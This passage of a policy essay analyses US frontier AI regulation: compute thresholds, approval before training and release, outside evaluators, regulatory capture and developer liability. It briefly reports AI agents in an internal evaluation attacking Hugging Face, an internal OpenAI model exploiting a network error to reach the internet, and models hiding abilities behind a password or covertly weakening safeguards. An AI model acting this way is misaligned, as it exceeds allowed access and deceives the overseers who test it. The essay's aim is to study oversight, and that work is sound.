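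Approving individual sets of weights is the worst of the three options, because it would delay harmless fixes but let a developer deploy a thousand new agents on approved weights without further review. A workable law would probably require the regulator to approve a system within stated limits and to inspect the developer's procedure for making changes.

### Thresholds

Laws that define frontier models by computing power usually count the arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used in training.

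| Law or proposal | Threshold for the model | Threshold for the developer's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | None |
| California SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years |

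A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training begins. It multiplies six by the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), then by the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses a trillion weights and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. An inspector can check this estimate against the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^26 operations would take 32,000 chips about three months. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost $140 million.

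SB 1047 would have calculated the cost of training at the average market price of cloud computing when training started, so a company that owned its chips could not have avoided the law by reporting a lower internal cost. New York's original law also had a $100 million test, and a clause covering smaller models trained to imitate frontier models, known as distilled models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state dropped both in March.

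A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training becomes more efficient. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. Over four years, the first trend would cut the computation needed by a factor of 64, and both together would cut the cost by a factor of 256. A model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would need only about 1.6 × 10^24 in 2028, far below the threshold. Many more companies could also afford 10^26 operations by then.

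The regulator would have reason to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, and to raise it to avoid getting too many applications. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Another option is to cover every model whose training run is at least a tenth the size of the largest so far. Forecasters expected this to capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. However, a dangerous model would eventually stop being covered just because other models had become larger.

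The count also leaves out some of the computation that makes models capable. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o to reason at length. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the computation used for GPT-4o's initial training, but the score on a difficult science test rose from 48% to 77%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. When a developer distils a smaller model from a larger one, most rules also don't count the computation that went into the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation.

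Using more computation when a model answers questions causes a similar problem. Researchers have estimated that giving a model 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per question can substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training computation. So a user with a large enough budget might get a model trained with 10^24 operations to perform as well as one trained with 10^26. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that a shift toward computation at the time of use may invalidate the assumptions behind training thresholds.

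Epoch AI still sees a use for thresholds, because developers know roughly before training how much computation they will use, and auditors can check it afterwards. But a threshold should only decide which models get closer review. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26 operations, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator should therefore be able to review a model below the threshold when early tests look worrying.

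### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* would require approval at two main points, before a large training run and before deployment. It describes a Federal AI Administration that would borrow most of its procedures from aircraft certification.

A company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would first apply for permission. It would describe the model and the data, show that its data centres could resist thieves, and predict what the model could do at several checkpoints during training. If the model did much better than predicted, the regulator could demand stronger security or stop the run. Companies would have reason to predict accurately, because a high estimate would mean paying for unnecessary precautions and a low one would risk a pause.

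During training, the regulator and the company would agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. After training, the company would run the tests. The regulator would have full access to the model and would repeat some of the tests, preferably without saying in advance which ones. If the model met every requirement, the company would receive its deployment card. Inspections and further tests would continue after release.

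Approval before training has one clear advantage over testing a finished model, because thieves can steal a model, or employees can misuse it, before the company applies to release it. But the scheme depends on developers forecasting a model's abilities, which they may be unable to do because some abilities appear unexpectedly. It also assumes a new generation of models every one or two years. OpenAI published safety reports on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 less than three months apart in 2026, so the regulator would need a quick procedure for models that share most of their training.

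The blueprint identifies five problems that could defeat the scheme without much more work:

1. A company might secretly use an unapproved model, or get one model approved and deploy another.
2. Nobody may be able to write a complete list of safety requirements.
3. Tests may be too unreliable to show that a model meets them.
4. The computing threshold may stop separating dangerous models from safe ones.
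5. Delays and costs could weaken America's lead in AI.

Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 ran into incomplete requirements and unreliable tests. A developer could defeat even a perfect test by training a model to hide its abilities until a user entered a password. The regulator might then examine an apparently weak model while the company's engineers secretly used its full abilities.

*Certified Safe* relies partly on whistleblowers to expose this sort of fraud. A Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors and told regulators about the company's cheating software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021, which suggests that rewards can expose hidden misconduct. According to Cooley, New York removed the RAISE Act's special protections for whistleblowers when it amended the law, while California kept its own.

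### Models used inside the company

A rule that applies only at release lets a developer use its most powerful model internally for months. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal evaluation. Lorica also describes a September case in which an internal OpenAI model exploited a network error to gain limited internet access.

The case for earlier approval has become stronger as models take over AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Infobae reported in October that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The research figure matters more here because a model that leads research, rather than just writing code for experiments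 people have chosen, helps decide what the next model will be like. If it made a subtle mistake or deliberately weakened a safeguard, its successor could inherit the fault before any outsider had tested either model.

Current American law places few requirements on developers' internal use of their models. Large developers in California must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and New York will require the same, normally every three months. California's summaries are confidential, according to the State Assembly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, but its definition of deployment covers only access by third parties. The SAFE AI Act would require government tests before internal use.

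The main objection is that this would regulate research. Developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, and scientists have to use a version to learn whether it is dangerous. If each one needed approval, developers could wait weeks for an experiment that then fails. The scope of the rule is also hard to define. Lorica asks whether a coding agent would count as self-improving if it improved the software used for training, or if it ran experiments and picked the best result.

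Lorica thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors, but he wonders who would set the standard. He is less convinced by proposals to make developers release a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Public use might not reveal what the model would do with access to a company's training systems, and it would expose the public to the model first.

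Governments already regulate some research because of the danger it creates. The FDA reviews drug trials before they begin, and American laboratories must register with the government before working with the most dangerous pathogens. An AI law could similarly require approval based on what a model has access to. Developers could study a new model freely in a sealed environment, but would need approval before letting it change training code, reach the internet or direct large numbers of other agents. The regulator would not have to decide whether a task counted as research or self-improvement.

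### Could a company train a model in secret?

*Certified Safe* considers secret training one of the easier problems. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips, and few data centres have enough of them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. The smallest such cluster, at 40% of its maximum speed, would need about a month to reach 10^26 operations.

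Inspectors could compare a company's electricity and chip records with its declared training runs. Regulators could require cloud providers to check who their customers are, as banks do, which would help reveal a company that split one run between two providers. Researchers have proposed chips that record how people use them.

These methods would work less well as training became more efficient. The 2028 model in the earlier example needs 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which about 1,500 H100 chips could perform in a month. Inspectors would also have trouble telling some kinds of training from ordinary use, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training generating answers, as it does for customers. Secret internal use is even harder to detect, because running a few copies of a legally trained model takes little computing power. *Certified Safe* therefore rates unapproved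 use as a much more serious problem than unapproved training.

### Open weights and foreign developers

A national law can reach foreign developers that want American customers. The FDA can keep an Indian factory's drugs out of American pharmacies without having authority over the factory, and an AI regulator could similarly bar American cloud companies and app stores from offering unapproved models. This would protect most children from a dangerous foreign chatbot, but it would do little to stop a hacker from downloading a model's weights from a foreign website and running them privately.

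The time approval can gain against such attackers depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which matters more for attacks on computer networks.

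A three-month safety review would erase an American developer's whole lead on Raschka's general measure but only about half its lead in hacking. The loss might be smaller, because foreign developers can train on the outputs of released American models and would have to wait longer for the newest ones. Congress could reduce the loss further by making reviews shorter for hosted models than for open-weight models.

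## Who runs the tests and who decides

However Congress defines a new model, the regulator will need test results to decide whether to allow its release. The developer has the model, the computers and most of the experts needed to produce those results, but it also wants to launch.

An outside tester's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses it, what it may see and whether it may publish. Who pays matters less than one might expect. Drug companies' fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs, but a company that dislikes its reviewers can't take its application to another agency. An AI evaluator funded by charity might still be unable to test a model thoroughly or publish its findings if the developer gave it only one week with the finished model and kept a veto over its report.

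### Why the FDA can use companies' own trials

Drug companies pay for most of the trials behind new drugs, choose the hospitals and usually analyse the data. In 2017 a review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies, found that company-funded studies were 27% more likely than others to report that a product worked. Their methods were no worse by the usual measures, so the bias probably comes from choices that those measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with a poor dose of an old one. In a 2006 review of head-to-head trials of antipsychotics, the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-funded trials. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on who paid.

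Companies can also keep bad results out of the journals. In 2008 researchers compared the published record on antidepressants with the FDA's files, which covered 74 trials. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive and 22 were never published. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

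The FDA knew more than the doctors because it doesn't rely on what companies choose to publish. Companies must also register most trials in a public database around when they enrol the first patient, and name the primary endpoint. This makes it harder to drop a failed trial quietly or to promote whichever outcome looked best. Before registration became standard in 2000, 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute found a significant benefit. Only 2 of 25 did afterwards. Other things changed over those years, but the size of the drop suggests that having to commit to an endpoint in advance also helps researchers who have no drug to sell.

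FDA inspectors visit hospitals and compare patients' charts with the data the company submitted. The agency's statisticians receive results for each patient and can redo the analysis. People who commit fraud can go to prison. An Alabama doctor who enrolled about 400 people in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek and made up much of the data received a sentence of nearly five years.

Carpenter (2024) writes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the FDA sees trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. The agency also tends to want more proof than the company would, so companies run more experiments than they otherwise would.

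An AI regulator could copy the safeguards used in drug trials. Developers would register each safety test before running it, state how many attempts they planned, keep complete logs and face prosecution for faking them. With access to the model, the regulator could also rerun many of the tests within days, whereas the FDA can't repeat a three-year cancer trial to check the result. But it couldn't rerun the model's training or months of internal use, so it would need the developer's records and the cooperation of its staff to learn what happened during those periods.

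### What outside evaluators can see

AI companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 essay from the Council on Foreign Relations. Two of its three authors used to be AI advisers in the federal government.

Some evaluators have recently had much more access. For its spring report on rogue deployments, METR could read the chains of thought of four companies' internal models and study unpublished evidence about how those companies controlled their agents. The companies decided which of that evidence METR could make public, but had no editorial control over the report. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), this access made it possible to state the limits of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR also found it more promising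 to examine a whole company at regular intervals than a single model at launch, when most approval proposals would have the tests done.

Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise.

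A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It will set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with the company. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work.

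Under the publication rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its report. It may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer told Apollo that staff had ignored an alert, and no log of the alert survived, OpenAI could decline to confirm the story. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

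The September White House accord covers more companies but is less demanding. By 31 December, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, and the list of deadlines includes nothing about what the auditor may see or publish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with a firm that never publishes a report.

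### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the investigation too.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later described a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

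Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was drafting its policies while the work went on. They also deny leaking a story about Astra to a news site.

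The letter gives different explanations for the other two cases. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked for the access to end, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident.

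Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The researchers have described particular events, while OpenAI has described only the type of violation. An employer may have legal or privacy reasons for saying little. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing evaluators' access. The work continued under a new agreement that OpenAI signed with METR less than six weeks later. The access OpenAI granted is narrower than Altman promised, but no public evidence links that to the dismissals.

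Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals matter to outside testing because evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. An engineer who doesn't know which conversations could get her fired will probably say less. Whistleblower laws may not help. California's protects employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger, but it doesn't cover telling METR. Congress could fix this by protecting employees who report such dangers to approved evaluators.

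### Four ways to organise the testing

An approval law could assign testing to a government agency, to licensed private firms, to a body run by the industry, or to government examiners stationed inside the companies. The table shows how each arrangement would typically work, though a law could change most of the details.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | What the tester sees | What the public sees |
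|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The law | Whatever the law makes developers show | Reports, with secrets removed |
| Licensed private evaluators | Developers | Usually the developer | Whatever the licensing rules guarantee | Whatever the licensing rules require |
| Industry body | Developers, as members | The body | At first, what developers volunteer | Undecided |
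| Examiners inside companies | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The government | Daily work, staff and records | Little, if AI follows banking |

A government agency could run the tests. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the job to the Department of Energy. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says developers who refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day. OpenAI's blueprint would give the testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

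A government tester has classified intelligence and expertise on weapons that no company can match. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. But the government currently lacks guaranteed access to models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. Hawley's bill allows 90 days to set up the whole programme, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute needed five months to build and secure one test network. An agency that couldn't keep up would have to delay every model or trust the developers' own results.

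**Licensed private evaluators.** Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version of this idea "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms. The firms would compete to invent better and cheaper methods, and could pay enough to attract good engineers. The government would supervise them and withdraw the licence of any firm that failed. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act also rely on private testers, but the government would decide whether to block a model.

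If developers choose their own evaluators, they may shop for a lenient one. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, had to hire private auditors to check their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for soot and dust, but when researchers had the measurements repeated, they found that 59% did. In a randomised trial, the state then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

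Anthropic's draft bill would adopt only a small part of this remedy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But auditors in Gujarat had a reason to report good results even without a bonus, because a strict auditor could expect to lose the next contract. The problem would be worse in AI, where an evaluator that lost one developer as a client might lose a fifth of its market.

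Randomly assigning evaluators would solve most of this, but it would also remove the customer choice that drives competition in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. They rely instead on licensing, which works if the government can recognise a lax evaluator in time. For pollution, the government can check an evaluator's work by measuring a chimney's emissions again. But for catastrophic risks, a lax evaluator may have the same record as a strict one for years, until a disaster happens. A regulator would therefore have to repeat some of the tests, and would need many of the experts that licensing was supposed to save it from hiring.

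In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees, that can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the United States. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar one.

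Such a body could start quickly, because it would have the companies' money and some of their staff. The companies might also support it because they fear one another's mistakes. American nuclear companies set up a joint inspection body in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they knew that a second accident at any plant could shut them all down.

The Council on Foreign Relations essay compares industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took before 2008 from the banks whose securities they rated. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. FINRA tries to prevent similar industry influence by giving public representatives a majority on its board. It also has more than 3,000 member firms, so few could hurt it much by leaving. An AI body might have only six, and as long as membership was voluntary, a threat to leave from Google or OpenAI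 could be enough to make it weaken a standard.

The SAFE AI Act draft would station government evaluators at AI developers. American regulators already do this in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and bank regulators have permanent teams at the largest banks.

Resident examiners can spot problems that would be missed by testing only at launch. An examiner at OpenAI on 27 June could have seen the alert about odd network activity and asked why the hacking evaluation was still running. Resident examiners can also check models that a company uses internally and may never launch.

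Placing examiners inside a company doesn't guarantee that they will notice trouble or act on it. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on risky bets, although one regulator alone had around 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld some information and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warnings they did receive. Examiners who spend years inside a company may also start to see things its way, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its on-site inspectors after at most seven years. AI examiners would probably need to move more often, though the regulator would lose some of their useful knowledge with each move.

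These arrangements can work together. With so few developers, the best combination is probably a small government agency with its own examiners. The agency would also hire private evaluators for specialised tests, assign them to developers and pay them from a common fund. That would use some private-sector expertise without letting developers choose their own evaluators.

### Capture by the industry

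An industry has captured a regulator when the regulator puts the companies' interests ahead of the public's. Capture rarely requires bribery, because the two sides talk every week, the companies know more than the regulator, and the regulator's staff may want to work for them one day. Boeing's own employees did much of the FAA's checking.

The FDA came under suspicion of regulatory capture after it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021. One large trial suggested a benefit and an almost identical one did not. None of the agency's 11 outside advisers would accept the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway because it reduced a protein in the brain, which the agency accepted as a surrogate endpoint. A congressional investigation later found that agency staff had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, including on a joint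 briefing document for the advisers. Investigators found no bribery, and FDA staff may sincerely have believed in the drug. Biogen stopped selling it in 2024.

The prospect of industry jobs adds to the danger that reviewers will be lenient. A 2016 study of 26 former FDA cancer-drug reviewers found that 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. That doesn't show they were lenient at the FDA, since companies also want to hire reviewers who know how to find fault.

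People in AI already move among developers, evaluators and government. Balesni helped found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should apply SB 53, one contributor has since moved to Anthropic and another to the state agency that handles SB 53 reports. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and argued against Tegmark's proposed ban on superintelligence, now works at OpenAI.

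A long ban on agency staff moving to the industry would reduce the temptation to favor future employers, but it might leave an AI agency with nobody to hire. A shorter ban, combined with a rule that former employees of a developer may not judge its models, would be more practical.

Developers could also influence the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have the government develop its evaluation methods with the companies it tests, and Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Khan proposes public consultation, with written reasons for each change. The Council on Foreign Relations essay would go further and keep all industry money out of writing the standards, but would let companies pay for shared testing equipment.

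### Political misuse of a veto

Politicians can still control a regulator that is independent of the industry. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled the agency. No health secretary had publicly done that before on such a decision. In April 2013 a federal judge called her action "politically motivated" and "scientifically unjustified", and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction.

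The judge had good evidence because the testers and the politician had disagreed in public. Margaret Hamburg, who ran the FDA, had said in a statement that the science supported wider access. If Sebelius had also controlled the scientific review, or if the FDA had kept its conclusion secret, a court would have had much less evidence. The case supports giving the testing and the decision to different people, and making the testers publish their findings before the official decides. But correcting the decision took 16 months, longer than many AI models stay on the market.

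The federal government's present power over AI comes with few procedural protections. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that President Trump has taken control of frontier releases "in near-total secrecy" and without clear authority from Congress. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without published standards, which supports the charge of secrecy. An approval law would give officials a stronger veto, but it could also require them to apply published standards, meet a deadline, give written reasons and defend their decisions in court.

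Congress might also try to make the regulator independent of the president, but the Constitution limits its power to do so. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, although Congress had tried to prevent this. All three leading AI bills place the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. Published standards and a right of appeal are therefore more dependable protections than a fixed term of office.

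An administration could also misuse its power over who counts as a qualified tester. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Shared beliefs can bias a tester, as money can, so evaluators should disclose their donors. But an official who wanted friendlier results could use the same complaint to exclude the strictest evaluators. It would be fairer to judge evaluators by their work, for instance by hiding a flaw in a model and seeing which of them find it.

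Publishing test findings protects against both capture and political pressure, but some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. A full report on how a model helped to design a virus would be useful to terrorists. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, any body that tests every frontier model would probably also become a major target for spies. The regulator could publish its decision and the standard it applied, and show the dangerous evidence only to a judge and a second group of testers with security clearance.

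## What legal shields AI developers have and want

The liability half of the proposal would deny AI developers any special protection from lawsuits, but as of early December 2026 they have little such protection. No American statute gives a developer general immunity on the ground that its product is an AI model. A 2025 Texas law offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing, but only against the state's penalties under that law.

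Developers have other defences, most of them available to any website, publisher or software company. Legislators have rejected or not yet passed the broad shields proposed specifically for AI.

| Possible shield | Where it comes from | Special to AI? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Federal statute | No | Strong for other people's posts, doubtful for text a model writes |
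| "A chatbot is not a product" | Court doctrine | No | Unsettled, and it failed in the leading case |
| Free speech | The Constitution, as courts apply it | No | Unsettled |
| Difficulty of proving cause and fault | Ordinary law | No | A serious obstacle, but not a shield |
| Military-contractor defence | Court doctrine | No | Probably little use for off-the-shelf models |
| Arbitration clauses, damages caps and indemnities | Contracts | No | Common, but they don't bind strangers |
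| Immunity for publishing safety reports | Proposed in Illinois | Yes | Stuck in the state senate |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Proposed in Congress | Yes | Not passed |

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, a year after a New York court held an online service responsible for a user's post. The statute stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a doctor, the doctor can sue the user but not Facebook. A service loses this protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating the information.

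That exception probably covers a chatbot's reply. The user supplies the question and other people wrote the training data, but neither composed the answer. When the Supreme Court heard a Section 230 case against Google in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not protect an AI that generates poetry. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said it doesn't cover generative AI.

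Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a law firm's analysis, argues that the protection extends to generative AI platforms. It draws on rulings that protect services when they recommend other people's posts, much as an editor decides where to print a story. But the firm acknowledges that Facebook had that protection so long as it "did not create the content itself". The argument is therefore stronger for a chatbot that copies a newspaper's sentence than for one that writes its own.

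A March 2026 ruling about adverts, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, supports the same conclusion. A federal judge in California let claims proceed on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools could make it a creator of unlawful adverts. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, think platforms may lose Section 230 protection for such adverts if other courts agree. An advertiser usually supplies some of the material, so a developer whose model writes the whole reply would have a weaker claim to protection. However, Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

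Many plaintiffs avoid the question by suing over a chatbot's design. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), another law firm's review, found that judges were often willing to consider these claims without discussing Section 230. An important precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply, because the parents were complaining about Snap's own design.

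Developers may still force a court to rule on Section 230. In November 2025 OpenAI listed it among its defences in a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

### Product, service or speech

A plaintiff claiming strict product liability must show that the defendant sold a product. In California, product liability covers tangible products but not services, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that courts should extend this liability to features of social media platforms.

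In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them as tools, and it suggested that faulty software might be one too. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom resembles the guidebook, while one whose age check doesn't work resembles faulty software.

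The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *AI Chatbot Lawsuit Clears Key Legal Hurdle in Landmark Case*, she dismissed only one claim. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers also represented Garcia, notes that Google had to stay in the case because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew about the harms.

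Conway's distinction is clear for a missing age check but less so for a chatbot that agrees with everything a suicidal user writes. The developer's training produces that behavior, so it is a design flaw, but the harm comes from the chatbot's words. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

The settlement also left the free-speech defence undecided. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all private injury claims, because they challenged expressive speech. Supporters of this position also say that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. If they are right, most such suits would fail, including those for negligence, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. Plaintiffs would have to show that the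 chatbot's words met the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, so Character.AI could have raised the defence again later.

Older cases about speech blamed for deaths don't settle the matter either. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit by parents whose son had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's songs. But Osbourne was singing to the public, whereas a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just described a plan to die. In 1997 a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, and an AI developer is unlikely to make a similar concession.

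Negligence law covers services as well as products, so plaintiffs who sue for negligence can avoid the question of what counts as a product. Defendants can still raise a free-speech defence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users.

### Proving cause and fault

Plaintiffs must prove cause and fault under the ordinary law that applies to everyone, so this requirement is not a liability shield. In practice, though, it may protect developers more than Section 230 does.

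Many things contribute to a suicide, and courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own decision rather than the legal result of someone else's carelessness. Courts make exceptions, such as when a hospital or jail was responsible for the person's care. Families suing over chatbots have to persuade a court to make another exception or show that the chatbot did more than fail to help.

The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI claims both strict product liability and negligence, and its evidence is unusually detailed. It alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content. If that is right, OpenAI can't easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

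OpenAI has a stronger argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. American courts rarely require people to protect strangers from somebody else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, as a therapist has with a patient. This rule doesn't settle whether a chatbot that talks to a troubled man every night is more like a therapist or a bookshop. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the same shooting argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI.

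Developers can also win under ordinary liability law. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without relying on any special protection for AI. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the reply as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce false answers counted against a finding of negligence.

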